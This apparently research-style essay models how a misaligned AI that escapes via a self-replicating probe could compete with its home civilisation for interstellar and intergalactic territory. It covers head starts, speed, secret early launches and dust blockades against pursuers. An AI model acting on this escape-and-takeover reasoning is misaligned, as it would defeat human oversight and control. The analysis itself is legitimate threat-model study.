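| 100 light years, 0.5c, τ = 40 | 40 | 0.25% | 440 |

A rogue AI's first stop is harder for pursuers to find if it is distant, but the distance also gives the home civilisation much longer to launch before it loses most of its territory.

If only the first trip is slow, because the AI had to build its probe quickly, every date is later by the extra travel time. In the five-year example, a first trip at a tenth of the speed of light takes 80 years longer. The losses then begin in year 85 and become total in year 125.

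A higher speed limit for both sides can leave the home civilisation worse off. By the cube law, the volume it could settle without a rival grows with v³, but the rogue share grows too. It ends up with a volume proportional to

v³ × (1 − v(H − τ)/(2d))

In the five-year example with a launch in year 25, that comes to 6% of the affectable universe at half the speed of light, 10.5% at three quarters and 1% at 99%. Olson finds the same pattern for a civilisation that starts to expand when it sees a distant rival. Above about 75% of the speed of light, raising the common speed limit further reduces what the latecomer gets.

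### What a year of waiting costs

Between years 5 and 45 of the example, the home civilisation loses 2.5% of everything it could have settled for each further year it delays. Without a rival, it would lose about one part in 5 billion per year, on Ord's figures. The competitor therefore makes the loss from each year of delay about 125 million times as large.

Even a small chance that a probe has escaped would then outweigh the ordinary loss from delay. If the home civilisation thought there was one chance in a million of a rogue launch like the one in the example, it would lose an expected 25 parts in a billion of the reachable universe for each further year it waited between those dates, which is 125 times Ord's figure.

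This complicates the case for long deliberation before humanity settles distant space. Some people would accept centuries of deliberation, or even a million years, because delay alone loses so little. *To reduce astronomical waste*, an online essay, argues for taking one's time before expanding. A commenter on the essay replied that a group that waits may find the space around it already taken by others, who could stop its probes from passing through, and that a group might deliberately launch early and try to benefit from other people's research later.

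The formula supports the commenter. Suppose a rogue lineage spreads at half the speed of light and has a replication time of 40 years. If the home civilisation deliberates for 1,000 years after the rogue launch, it loses everything unless the lineage's first stop is more than 240 light years away. If the first stop is 10 light years away, the home civilisation can keep its loss to 1% only by launching within about 40 years and five months of the rogue launch.

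But a civilisation could keep deliberating after it launches, because radio signals travel faster than probes. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe at half the speed of light would take 5 million years to get there and a message would take half that. The home civilisation could send probes now, with orders only to claim systems and wait, and take up to 2.5 million years to decide what the probes should do in Andromeda. It would have longer for more distant galaxies.

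It would be difficult to design probes that keep accepting genuine instructions and rejecting forged ones for millions of years, through many generations of copies. A mistake in that part of the design would spread to every system they claimed, so a civilisation that has just survived a misaligned AI might reasonably want a few years to check it. With a replication time of 40 years, it could take those years without losing territory, provided it still launched by year 40, but with a replication time of five years, the delay might lose it some.

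### More than one rogue probe

If a second rogue probe leaves with the first and stops 10 light years away on the opposite side of the Sun, it claims a cone of its own. In the five-year example the forfeited share doubles to 50% for a launch in year 15, and the loss is total in year 25 instead of year 45. For N probes sent in random directions, with every first stop at the same distance, the expected share is

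1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

where s is the share that one probe would take. A launch in year 7 forfeits 5% to one probe and an expected 40% to ten. A launch in year 15 forfeits 25% to one and 94% to ten.

Olson calls a civilisation "trapped" when its expansion ends at somebody else's boundary in every direction. He shows that two rivals can trap a civilisation if they all expand at the same high speed and the rivals are far enough apart in its sky. A home civilisation trapped by several rogue probes keeps a pocket of stars around the Sun, a negligible part of the reachable universe.

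But extra probes don't change when losses begin. If the home civilisation launches in all directions within τ years, its craft reach every first stop before any copies leave. The craft must be able to destroy or disable what they find there, since the probes will have arrived first.

### Taking the nearby stars first

A cautious home civilisation might want to secure its own neighbourhood before it sends anything farther. At equal speeds, this loses much more territory than it secures, because the nearby stars are a negligible part of what the civilisation could reach. If its craft stop at those stars and take τ years to build the next generation there, its distant expansion is delayed by τ years. In the five-year example, that delay loses another 12.5% of the reachable universe, and a replication time of 40 years could raise the loss from zero to 100%. Holding the nearby systems doesn't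 block rogue craft either, unless the home civilisation can hit them as they fly past.

The long-range craft should therefore leave at the same time as the short-range ones, if the home civilisation can afford both. If it can't, going to the nearby stars first may be the faster option. Suppose it could send a few small craft to neighbouring stars on all sides in year 10, but could not pay for a full launch until year 45. With a replication time of five years, the new colonies would start sending out craft of their own soon enough to match a full launch in year 15, and the loss would fall from 100% to 25%. (Sandberg has another argument for taking nearby resources first, which is that they pay for faster craft later, but that gives up the assumption of equal speeds.)

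### The expansion of space

The derivation used ordinary geometry, but the race takes place in an expanding universe over billions of years. Ord describes how using *conformal time* removes this difference. Light always covers one comoving light year per conformal year. As space expands, each conformal year lasts longer in ordinary time, and the whole infinite future fits into the next 16.5 billion conformal years.

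On a map that plots comoving distance against conformal time, light travels in straight lines, and so does any craft that keeps to a constant fraction of light speed. The arrival times are therefore the same as before, with conformal years in place of ordinary ones, and the boundary is the same cone. Over the few decades covered by H, τ and the first trip, space grows by only a few parts in a billion, so the two kinds of year are practically equal. The only difference is that neither side can go beyond a maximum distance, which is about 8 billion light years at half the speed of light. This limit is the same in every direction, so the shares don't change.

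The craft rarely have to stop and relaunch to keep up their speed. Sandberg reports Armstrong's calculation that a craft travelling at half the speed of light and relaunching once every billion years gets about 98% as far as one that never slows down.

If the craft instead coast the whole way, the ones that left later have been slowing for less time, so at any given date they are very slightly faster. If launched at half the speed of light, they eventually close about half the gap. Near the edge of their range, the 25% in the example would become about 38%, and the 100% would become about 74%.

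### Whether a lead of decades is enough

The formula is least reliable in other galaxies. It treats the two expansions as perfectly smooth spheres and assigns each point to whichever sphere reaches it first, even though their edges are never more than 20 light years apart in the five-year example.

Olson gives each galaxy to the first side that reaches it, because self-replicating craft can fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to travel between galaxies. This is reasonable for civilisations that started hundreds of millions of light years apart, but the rogue lineage and the home civilisation start as neighbours and reach every distant galaxy within about 40 years of each other. In 40 years at half the speed of light, the first to arrive can spread only 20 light years from its landing site, in a galaxy that may be 100,000 light years across. If the other side lands thousands of light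 years away, each will fill the part nearer its own landing site, dividing the galaxy about evenly.

Small delays could also reverse the order of arrival. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, expects craft to spend 1,000 to 10,000 years at each galaxy before moving on. A thousand-year stop that took 4% longer than planned would erase a 40-year lead.

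Detours matter less, because two rivals that start 10 light years apart can use the same routes and be delayed equally. In a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with no jump longer than 60 million light years, Olson found that the shortest routes were on average 1.1% longer than a straight line, which adds more than 5 million light years to a journey of 500 million. The rivals' delays at stops, however, need not match. Sandberg similarly concludes that when rivals start from the same place and both reach the speed limit, neither has an advantage, and a further launch is a gamble that one's own craft will arrive first or that the other side's will fail.

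If the two sides send similar numbers of craft, the lineage would take about half of each distant galaxy, whether the home civilisation launched in year 15 or year 45. Even a head start of 1,000 years is worth only 500 light years of travel. After those 1,000 years, the lineage would have claimed the stars around the Sun and be ahead in the rest of the Milky Way. But on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, one star's output is enough to send craft to every galaxy in range, so the home civilisation could still compete for other galaxies if the lineage let the home civilisation's craft leave.

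On this view, once a lineage exists, another year of delay would forfeit about one part in 100,000 of a distant galaxy instead of one part in 40. That is still tens of thousands of times Ord's figure, but most of the loss comes from letting the lineage start at all.

The cone formula is a better guide within the Milky Way, where both sides could send craft straight to each star. Outside the Milky Way, a lead of a few decades gives the lineage whole galaxies only if it can use that time to keep the other side out, for instance by sending craft to so many stars in each galaxy that the latecomer has nowhere to land. Armstrong and Sandberg plan for two to 40 probes per galaxy, which is far too few to do this.

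## Unequal speeds and resources: when a head start is overtaken

An even race requires both sides to travel at almost exactly the same speed. If the home civilisation's craft are even slightly faster, they gain on the rogue lineage all the way out, and beyond some distance they arrive first. The inequality behind the pursuit window also gives that distance. Suppose the lineage spreads at speed v₁ with a head start of H years, and the home civilisation follows at a higher speed v₂. The lineage then keeps a sphere around the Sun with a radius of

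R = H ÷ (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

and the home civilisation gets everything beyond it.

### How far a lead lasts

If the lineage has a 1,000-year head start and travels at half the speed of light, and its pursuers travel at 90%, the radius is 1,000 ÷ (2 − 1.11), or about 1,125 light years. By Ivliev's count of nearby systems, the lineage would hold at most 14 million systems, a small part of one galaxy.

| Head start | Rogue speed | Home speed | Radius the lineage keeps | What lies inside |
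|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.5c | 0.9c | 1,125 light years | The Sun's part of the Milky Way |
| 1,000 years | 0.5c | 0.51c | 25,500 light years | The Milky Way roughly as far as its centre |
| 1,000 years | 0.99c | 0.999c | 110,000 light years | All of the Milky Way's disc |
| 1 million years | 0.5c | 0.9c | 1.1 million light years | The Milky Way and its nearest companions |
| 1 million years | 0.99c | 0.999c | 110 million light years | Thousands of galaxies |

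Even in the last case, the lineage gets only about 3 parts in 10 million of the affectable universe.

The share depends only on the head start and on ε, the fraction by which the home civilisation's craft are faster:

forfeited share = (H ÷ (16.5 billion × ε))³

A civilisation that starts 1,000 years late can keep 99% of its territory if its craft are about 3 parts in 10 million faster. At half the speed of light, that is 42 metres per second. After a delay of a million years, its craft must be about 0.03% faster.

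Sandberg uses the same inequality to work out how long a group should wait for better engines. Over a billion light years, near the speed of light, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. The relevant speed is the average for the trip, including stops.

The formula slightly overstates what the lineage keeps, because the lineage starts expanding only when its first copies leave. If replication takes 40 years, the 1,125 light years falls to at most 1,080.

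Leaving the solar system is a bigger problem for the home civilisation. If the lineage began 10 light years away, then after 1,000 years at half the speed of light it surrounds the Sun to a distance of about 470 light years. The formula assumes that the lineage has left the solar system alone and lets the home civilisation's craft fly past. Sandberg's assumption that nobody can profitably seize a claimed system doesn't cover craft in flight.

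The lineage could, for example, scatter dust in the path of the home civilisation's craft. One Moon's mass of 2.5-microgram grains, spread over a sphere 100 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, would put about one grain in every square centimetre. A light, fast craft with a frontal area of one square centimetre would have a 37% chance of getting through, and the home civilisation could compensate by sending three times as many. With 20 Moon masses of dust, only about one craft in 500 million would get through. The lineage would have to lay the dust in the home civilisation's own outer system, so the blockade would work only if the home civilisation were too weak to stop the lineage or clear the dust away.

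### If the rogue craft are faster

When the rogue probe is faster, even a prompt launch by the home civilisation saves very little. Suppose the probe travels at 90% of light speed to a first stop 10 light years away and takes 40 years to replicate, while the home civilisation launches in year 40 at half the speed of light. At equal speeds, the home civilisation would have lost nothing by waiting until then. Here, the first rogue copies leave the stop in year 51, nine years before the home civilisation's craft reach it. The home civilisation ends up with a pocket of stars that extends 25 light years from the Sun in the direction away from the first stop, and less in every other direction.

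A long head start for the home civilisation doesn't solve this. Suppose the civilisation has been expanding at half the speed of light for a million years when a rogue probe escapes from the solar system and founds a lineage that expands 1% faster. If neither side changes its speed, the home civilisation keeps only a sphere about 50 million light years in radius, which is 2 parts in 10 million of the territory it would otherwise have reached.

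However, the home civilisation can change its speed. News of the escape travels by radio at the speed of light and reaches the edge of the settled region nearly a million years before the rogue craft do. If the colonies there can build equally fast craft in that time, they stay ahead. The home civilisation doesn't have to catch the probe, but it has to notice the launch, and its colonies have to believe the message.

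### What extra speed costs

A group that wants to go faster has to spend more energy on each probe. In *Space races*, Sandberg considers two groups from the same species that set out from the same place at the same time. Both can convert mass completely into energy. If a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed as a fraction of light speed is

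v = √(1 − f²)

Converting half the mass gives 87% of light speed. Reaching 99% takes about 86% of the mass.

If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins by sending probes of the same mass to the same destinations and spending its surplus on making them faster. At 87% of light speed, only 1% more energy per probe raises the speed by about 0.17%, which is enough to make up a 1,000-year head start within about 525,000 light years, a fifth of the way to the Andromeda galaxy.

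The poorer group could give up most of its targets and send fewer, faster probes to the best ones. If the richer group notices, it can do the same and still win, although it may have to postpone some other targets. The poorer group therefore needs to hide its plans or choose its targets unpredictably.

Waiting also favours the richer group. Tiny gains in speed justify long delays, so both groups have reason to wait until their engines are about as good as they can ever be. If both wait, the richer group wins the race, so the poorer group has an incentive to launch early and in secret. A rogue AI that is losing a struggle for the solar system is in the poorer group's position.

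A group can also collect resources on the way. Sandberg's example is a race to a destination 200 light years away. The first group has 80% of the solar system's resources, travels at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and puts the resources it gathers there into one fast trip, it arrives after 214 years. To win, it has to gather for between 7 and 40 years, since it would still be too slow if it stopped sooner and too far behind if it continued longer.

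But Sandberg allows 40 years for exploiting a new system, which would use up that whole window. This *near-far strategy* therefore fails over a distance of 200 light years unless industry can grow faster. It works much better between galaxies, where a few centuries of preparation make little difference. Sandberg adds that the first group made a major mistake by not sending its own faster probes to the same nearby stars.

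The lineage follows the strategy simply by spreading, but a home civilisation that starts centuries late may no longer be able to use it, because the lineage will already hold the nearby stars.

### Where the gains in speed run out

At some point more energy stops producing useful speed. Nobody knows exactly where, but dust, gas and the need to brake all set limits.

Sandberg's dust limit compares the energy of an impact with the energy that holds the probe together. With γ = 1/√(1 − v²), a probe of mass m can survive a grain of mass m_dust only if

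γ < 1 + km ÷ (m_dust c²)

where k is the energy needed to break all the bonds in a kilogram of material. For diamond, k is about 66 megajoules. Against a grain of 2.5 micrograms, a 30-gram probe is limited to about 13% of light speed, a 1-kilogram probe to 63% and a 5-kilogram probe to 91%. These are generous figures, because a probe could fail long before every bond in it broke. On the other hand, typical grains are more than a million times lighter, so much depends on how common the heavy ones are. Heavier probes can go faster, and a rocket that carries enough fuel to brake from high speed is usually heavy enough already.

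Small grains do damage too, by wearing away a craft's surface. Hoang (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated that a gram-scale craft travelling at 20% of light speed would lose about half a millimetre on a trip to the nearest stars. *Breakthrough Starshot*, a project to send such craft to Alpha Centauri, prompted the calculation. If erosion grows in proportion to distance, a journey of 1,000 light years through similar dust would wear away about 12 centimetres. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) gives an average of one dust impact every 3.2 seconds for a disc-shaped probe flying edge-on at 20% of light speed. Each impact has an energy of about 0.04 joules, which is mild enough for the probe to count the impacts with acoustic sensors.

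Predictions for higher speeds are less certain. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) points out that nobody can accelerate dust grains to such speeds in a laboratory, and that no theory describes what happens when they hit a solid target. Fast craft may need a thick, heavy shield in front.

The thin gas between the stars heats the probe as it travels. At 87% of light speed, the gas delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, about 34 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could go up to 99.995%.

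Braking from near light speed takes a lot of fuel even with a perfect engine. A rocket that turned all its fuel into light would need a launch mass 3.7 times its payload to stop from 87% of light speed, and 20 times its payload to stop from 99.5%. Realistic engines would need far more, as the earlier figures for fission and fusion showed.

If both sides approach the same limits, their speeds should be close. But a lead of 1,000 years lasts to the edge of the reachable universe only if the pursuers are less than about 6 parts in 100 million faster, which is 9 metres per second at half the speed of light. The light-speed limit alone doesn't bring their speeds that close. If the lineage travelled at 99.7% of light speed, a pursuer just below light speed would still make up 1,000 years within about 300,000 light years. For the lead to last, both sides would have to find practically the same best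 design and be equally quick at their stops.

Once neither side can go any faster, each can use extra resources only to send more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets. A richer group can secure the safe targets and leave the poorer one to gamble on the risky ones.

Sending a large number of probes would also take surprisingly few resources. On Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system, fully converted to energy where necessary, would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. If both sides' probes travelled at the same speed, a lineage with this technology could therefore take whole galaxies with a lead of only decades, instead of sharing them. If the home civilisation sent as many probes at a slightly higher speed, it would take those galaxies instead.

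### Who would be richer

When the probe leaves, the home civilisation has the resources of the Sun and the planets, while the probe's lineage is still a single machine.

One argument from an online debate about AI risk implies that the home civilisation would probably stay ahead. An AI aligned well enough to run research and industry could push technology to its limits and claim unowned resources in space. A misaligned AI that appeared later would lose even with equally good technology, because its opponent would have so much more industry. The argument fits a late escape best, because an aligned power would already be established. If the probe leaves during the original struggle, the home civilisation still has to establish that power while the probe is travelling.

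One reply in the same debate was that an AI under human control can expand only as fast as people allow. A vast industry in space would frighten many people, even if experts assured them it was safe, and winning them over could take a long time. The answer was that countries would also fear being outgrown by their rivals, which would push them to expand. A rogue probe would give people another reason to move quickly, but only if they knew about it and believed it could replicate.

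The value of an early industrial lead depends on how quickly industry grows. Another online analysis considers two AIs from rival countries that both want to settle other stars. It starts from Project Daedalus, a 1970s design for a 54,000-tonne fusion ship with a 500-tonne payload. The ship could reach 12% of light speed, or 6% if it had to save fuel for braking.

The speed of such a ship rises only with the logarithm of its mass. By that scaling, making it 2.7 times as heavy would raise the braking version from 6% to about 7.3% of light speed and cut the trip to the nearest star from 70 years to 58. If industry doubles once a year, it grows by a factor of 2.7 in about 17 months, so the bigger ship would arrive earlier despite the wait. Waiting longer would keep bringing the arrival forward until ships could reach about 19% of light speed.

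Under the analysis's forecast, industry would double much faster than once a year, so the side that started slightly earlier could have the resources to launch much faster ships than its rival. But faster ships help only if that side knows where its rival has gone. A rival that reaches one system unnoticed could use that system's resources to launch again, and the two sides might then split the galaxy in proportions that are hard to predict.

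The home civilisation's advantage could also disappear within decades. A probe travelling 10 light years at half the speed of light would arrive in 20 years. If it then needed 40 years to replicate, by year 60 it could have a swarm of collectors around its star comparable to the one the home civilisation might by then have built around the Sun. By year 1,000 its descendants would have reached about a million systems, while a home civilisation that spent those centuries recovering would still have only one.

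Armstrong and colleagues give a general reason to expect such growth. They assume *recursive manufacturing*, in which a group uses each new supply of resources to expand its industry. On that assumption, they find that expansion and escape are both fairly easy for any space-faring group of reasonable size, and that the eventual shape of society in space may depend on who expands first.

But a million stars would allow little more speed than one. The volume of space that a group must harvest to launch a given number of probes grows in proportion to the energy of each probe, so the radius of that volume grows only as the cube root of the energy. Sandberg calculates that going from 87% of light speed to a γ of 100 million, far beyond what ordinary matter could survive, would increase the radius only 464-fold. A long-undisturbed lineage could therefore match any speed the home civilisation reached,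 and the home civilisation could match the lineage's speed using the resources of the Sun alone. The lineage's extra resources would be more useful for sending more probes or blocking the home civilisation's way out.

A lineage that starts slowly can also speed up. In the first example, the home civilisation launches in year 1,000 at 90% of light speed, and the lineage has been spreading at 50%. If rogue colonies near the Sun see the launch and send a warning, the warning reaches the edge of rogue territory, about 1,000 light years out, in year 2,000. The home civilisation's craft pass the same point in year 2,111. The colonies there therefore have 111 years to launch craft at 90%. If they do, the lineage stays ahead in that direction permanently.

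The small radii in the table therefore apply only if the lineage can't improve its craft or doesn't notice the pursuit in time. A speed advantage is most useful in the first decades, when the lineage has few stars and perhaps only the engines it escaped with. Once the lineage has had 1,000 undisturbed years, the home civilisation should expect it to be at least as fast.

### How cosmic expansion makes borders final

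The expansion of space also lets fugitives permanently outrun a faster rival. Sandberg notes that this requires a lead long enough for them to settle places the rival can no longer reach. A craft at 50% of light speed would need a head start of about 320 million years to stay ahead of one at 51% for ever. A craft at 99% would need about 150 million years to stay ahead of one at 99.9%. Head starts of decades or centuries are far too short unless the speeds are almost identical.

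Cosmic expansion matters more after the territory has been divided. Ord calculates that something leaving Earth now at light speed could travel at most 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, and still return. Slower craft could likewise return from at most half their maximum range, which encloses only an eighth of the volume they can reach. Most of the territory is therefore too far away for expeditions to return or for colonies to send their resources home.

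Most colonies can't report back either. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance light can still travel as a budget that both the outward journey and every later message use up. If a civilisation expands at speed v, the share of its final volume in which a new colony can exchange n successive messages with home is

1 ÷ (1 + vn)³

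If a civilisation expands at half the speed of light, only 30% of the volume it settles can send even one message to the home galaxy, and 12.5% can also receive a reply. A civilisation that expands faster holds more territory, but a smaller share of that territory can stay in contact with the home galaxy.

Military help from home can reach an even smaller region. If a new colony finds a rogue neighbour and calls home for reinforcements, the first journey, the call and the second journey must all fit within the limit set by cosmic expansion. For ships travelling at half the speed of light, this is possible only within 3.3 billion light years of home, about 6% of the volume the civilisation could settle. Colonies farther away would have to defend themselves or get help from nearby settlements.

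Nearby settlements have far longer to interact. Olson calculates that the Milky Way and NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light years away, could exchange about 2,770 successive messages before expansion separates them for ever. The Milky Way and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70. Rivals in neighbouring galaxy groups would therefore have billions of years to negotiate with or attack each other, so a border that forms early could still change.

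The division of galaxies becomes final as galaxy groups lose contact with one another. On Ord's figures, that happens about 150 billion years from now for anything travelling at light speed, and about 12 billion years sooner for craft at half that speed. A civilisation expanding at a constant fraction of light speed would reach half of its galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion, so the galaxies it reaches last have the least time to be taken over by another civilisation.

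After that, the lineage can no longer threaten the home civilisation's separate galaxy groups, and the home civilisation can no longer recover what it lost. Ord points out that this isolation also stops disasters from spreading between groups. Rivals within the same group can still reach each other, because gravity holds its galaxies together. If the two sides share the Milky Way, their contest can continue long after every border outside the Local Group has become permanent.

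All of this depends on dark energy continuing to drive galaxies apart. If the expansion continued without a limit on how far ships could travel, any lasting speed advantage would eventually overcome any head start, and the slower side's share of the territory would shrink toward zero.

The expansion could also reverse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) models dark energy as a field that gradually settles towards its lowest energy. Given the chosen data and assumptions, there is a 93.8% probability that this lowest energy is negative, in which case the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse. But the lowest energy is not negative in the single best-fitting solution, and the calculation doesn't determine when a collapse would begin.

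Cosmologists still disagree about whether dark energy is changing. But if the universe does eventually collapse, galaxy groups that had lost contact could come back within reach of one another, and no border would be permanent until the collapse.

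## Other civilisations and what was ours to lose

So far we have assumed that only the rogue lineage and the home civilisation are expanding. If alien civilisations are expanding too, they will take some of the reachable universe whatever happens in the solar system, so a rogue launch can forfeit only what the home civilisation would otherwise have held.

### A cap on the loss

Suppose the home civilisation would have run into other expanding civilisations at a distance D in every direction. Under the first-arrival rule it would have stopped there, so the most that a rogue launch can take from it, as a share of the affectable universe, is about

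(D ÷ 16.5 billion light years)³

If D is 1.65 billion light years, a tenth of the maximum, the cap is 0.1% of the affectable universe, or about 20 million galaxies. A lineage that took a quarter of the home civilisation's territory would take 0.025% of the affectable universe, but the forfeited share would still be 25%.

The formula applies only if there are rivals on all sides. A single neighbour blocks expansion only in its own part of the sky. Its distance matters surprisingly little. Olson finds that, for a civilisation that starts expanding when it first sees a rival, moving the rival from just outside our supercluster to 8 billion light years away changes the civilisation's final territory by less than a factor of two over a wide range of expansion speeds.

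Alien rivals also make it less useful for the home civilisation to be faster than the lineage, because the sphere that a slower lineage keeps around the Sun takes up a larger share of the territory when the territory is smaller. A sphere with a radius of 110 million light years is a negligible part of the whole affectable universe, but it takes up 0.03% of a territory that ends at 1.65 billion light years. If the aliens were closer than 110 million light years, the home civilisation would never overtake the lineage.

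Other civilisations add little urgency, though. If everyone travels at half the speed of light, each year of delay moves our border with them a quarter of a light year closer to home. With D at 1.65 billion light years, we would lose about one part in 2 billion per year, compared with Ord's one part in 5 billion for an empty universe.

### How far away the neighbours are

Sandberg works out how rare civilisations would have to be for competition to disappear. If they are scattered at random with density λ, the median distance from one to its nearest neighbour is about 0.55 λ^(−1/3). A civilisation can ignore the others if the typical meeting distance is greater than the farthest it can reach, which Sandberg puts at 15.4 billion light years.

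The threshold as Sandberg prints it, λ < (4π/3)/d³, looks inverted, since it would allow about 17 civilisations within reach. One civilisation per reachable sphere is

λ = 3 ÷ (4πd³)

or about one for every 16 billion galaxies, on Ord's count. Even this is slightly too generous. Two civilisations that start at the same time can meet if their origins are up to 2d apart, so to expect no meeting at all, the density would have to be eight times lower.

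*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors, puts the density far above this threshold. In its model, "grabby" civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they fill and stop only where they meet each other. Each of the model's three parameters is based on a different piece of evidence.

The first is the number of *hard steps* in the evolution of advanced life, meaning steps that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that n such steps have all happened by time t grows as tⁿ. When a planet completes them all in time, the gaps between steps and the time left after the last one tend to be about equal. Earth has about 1.1 billion years of its 5.4-billion-year habitable window left, which suggests about four hard steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years,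 which suggests 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as their middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

Hanson and colleagues set the second parameter, how often grabby civilisations appear, by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time for such a civilisation to start. The third parameter is how fast these civilisations expand. Astronomers would see slow expanders as huge patches in the sky, and they see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

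Their main argument for the model is that humans seem to have arrived early. Most stars will last far longer than the Sun, so if advanced life has to pass several hard steps to evolve, most of it should appear late. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that finds it empty must arrive before then, which would explain why we are early.

They estimate that grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe, that humanity's descendants would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density they use, the affectable universe contains about 38 billion galaxies, so one civilisation would hold between 0.0003% and 0.08% of them. Those shares correspond to a D of 230 million to 1.5 billion light years.

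The estimate could be too low for us. In the simulations, the civilisations that start earliest end up with the most space, so we would get more if we are early even among grabby civilisations. The hard-steps idea is also contested. Kipping cites a forceful 2025 critique by Mills and colleagues, and without hard steps there is less of a puzzle for the grabby aliens model to explain.

Olson estimates the appearance rate α of expanding civilisations without relying on hard steps. He uses the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favours theories under which more observers in exactly our situation would exist. Every expanding civilisation was presumably once at humanity's stage, so a higher α implies more civilisations like ours. But if α is too high, expanders fill the universe before we can arise in an empty galaxy. Olson starts by giving every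 order of magnitude of α equal weight, then multiplies by α for the first effect and by the unfilled fraction of the universe for the second. This reduces the uncertainty about α to roughly three orders of magnitude.

If expanding civilisations travel at a fraction v of light speed, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is 1 − v³, and the expected number visible is 1/v³ − 1. At half the speed of light, the chance is 87.5% and the expected number is seven. At 90% of light speed, the chance falls to 27% and the expected number to about 0.4.

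Even if astronomers searched the whole sky and found nobody, Olson would expect the universe to fill up. The average fraction that stays empty for ever would be

1,268 ÷ (1,268 + 207,986 v³)

which is about 43% at a fifth of the speed of light and 5% at half. The two constants come from Olson's model of when planets with advanced life appear. After such a search, the average estimate of α implies about 15 new expanders per billion years, at the peak rate, in a volume the size of the affectable universe. That is roughly 100 in seven billion years. If they shared the volume equally, each would get 1%, equivalent to a D of about 3.6 billion light years, though late starters would get less.

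Olson regards SIA as his weakest assumption. Its effect is so strong that the details of cosmology and the width of the initial uncertainty hardly change the answer. In a well-known thought experiment, a "presumptuous philosopher" who trusts SIA keeps betting that life is plentiful even as experimental evidence against this accumulates.

| Estimate | Equivalent D | Most that a rogue launch could take from home |
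|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues, most crowded | 230 million light years | 0.0003% of the affectable universe |
| Hanson and colleagues, least crowded | 1.5 billion light years | 0.08% |
| Olson, after an empty search | 3.6 billion light years | 1% |
| Well below Sandberg's threshold | No rivals within reach | 100% |

The caps differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so the average depends almost entirely on the chance that we are alone. If that chance is 10%, and there is a 90% chance that the cap is 0.08%, the expected cap is just over 10% of the affectable universe, and more than 99% of it comes from the possibility that we are alone. Someone who finds grabby aliens quite likely should therefore reduce their estimate of what is at stake by about the probability they give to the aliens (here 90%), rather than by a factor of 1,000.

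### What an empty sky shows

The Hart-Tipler argument infers from the absence of visitors that nobody in the galaxy has ever set out for other stars. Hart calculated that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could spread through the Milky Way in 650,000 to 2 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermis Nor a Paradox* (2016) recounts how Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating machines and extended the conclusion to the whole universe. But Tipler never published a calculation that allowed for the expansion of space.

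Kipping takes up that extension with a deliberately simple model. A galaxy becomes "infected" when somebody in it launches a self-spreading technology or when a front from elsewhere arrives. Infection here means any lasting change that stops a region from producing new observers like us. The model has only three inputs: the rate λ at which galaxies produce such launches, the speed of the fronts and the earliest date at which launches can happen. The infected fraction today is

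f = 1 − exp(−kλ)

where k depends on the speed, the starting date and the density of galaxies. For the starting date, Kipping takes the 4.5 billion years that Earth needed to produce a technological species. A more cautious version adds 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form, based on the age of the oldest well-dated planetary system.

| Speed of the fronts | Earliest launches after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe by now |
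|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 galaxies |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million galaxies |
| Close to c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion galaxies |

Filling 99.9% of the universe instead of half takes only ten times as many launches. If our galaxy is typical, successful launches must therefore have been extremely rare.

Successful launches could be rare because most attempts fail or because hardly anyone makes them. Kipping's λ counts only launches that go on to spread, so it is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of success. With fronts moving at 0.1c from the earlier starting date, a success rate of one in 1,000 would already have filled half the universe if one galaxy in 1,000 had produced an attempt. But if only one galaxy in 10 million had produced an attempt, every attempt could have succeeded. We can therefore infer little from our existence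 about a particular rogue probe's odds of success, unless there is separate evidence that others have tried.

Some proposed explanations would directly affect a rogue lineage. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that civilisations might build probes to hunt down self-replicating ones, much like the "police probes" a home civilisation could send out. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan which found that such predators generally don't reduce the number of replicators by much. Readers of Centauri Dreams objected that one-way probes bring their builders no return, and that nobody knows whether a machine can survive the journey and keep copying itself. A misaligned AI might not care about getting a return, but its probes would still have to survive and replicate.

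There is also a selection effect. Nobody can arise in a region that a front has already overtaken, so every civilisation at our stage will find itself in a gap, even if 99.9% of the universe is full. Kipping notes that under the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, finding ourselves in a gap is hardly evidence about how full the universe is. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the number of observers like us is proportional to λ exp(−kλ), which is greatest when about 63% of the universe is already full. That nobody has overtaken us is therefore compatible with launches that succeed and happen fairly often on a cosmic scale.

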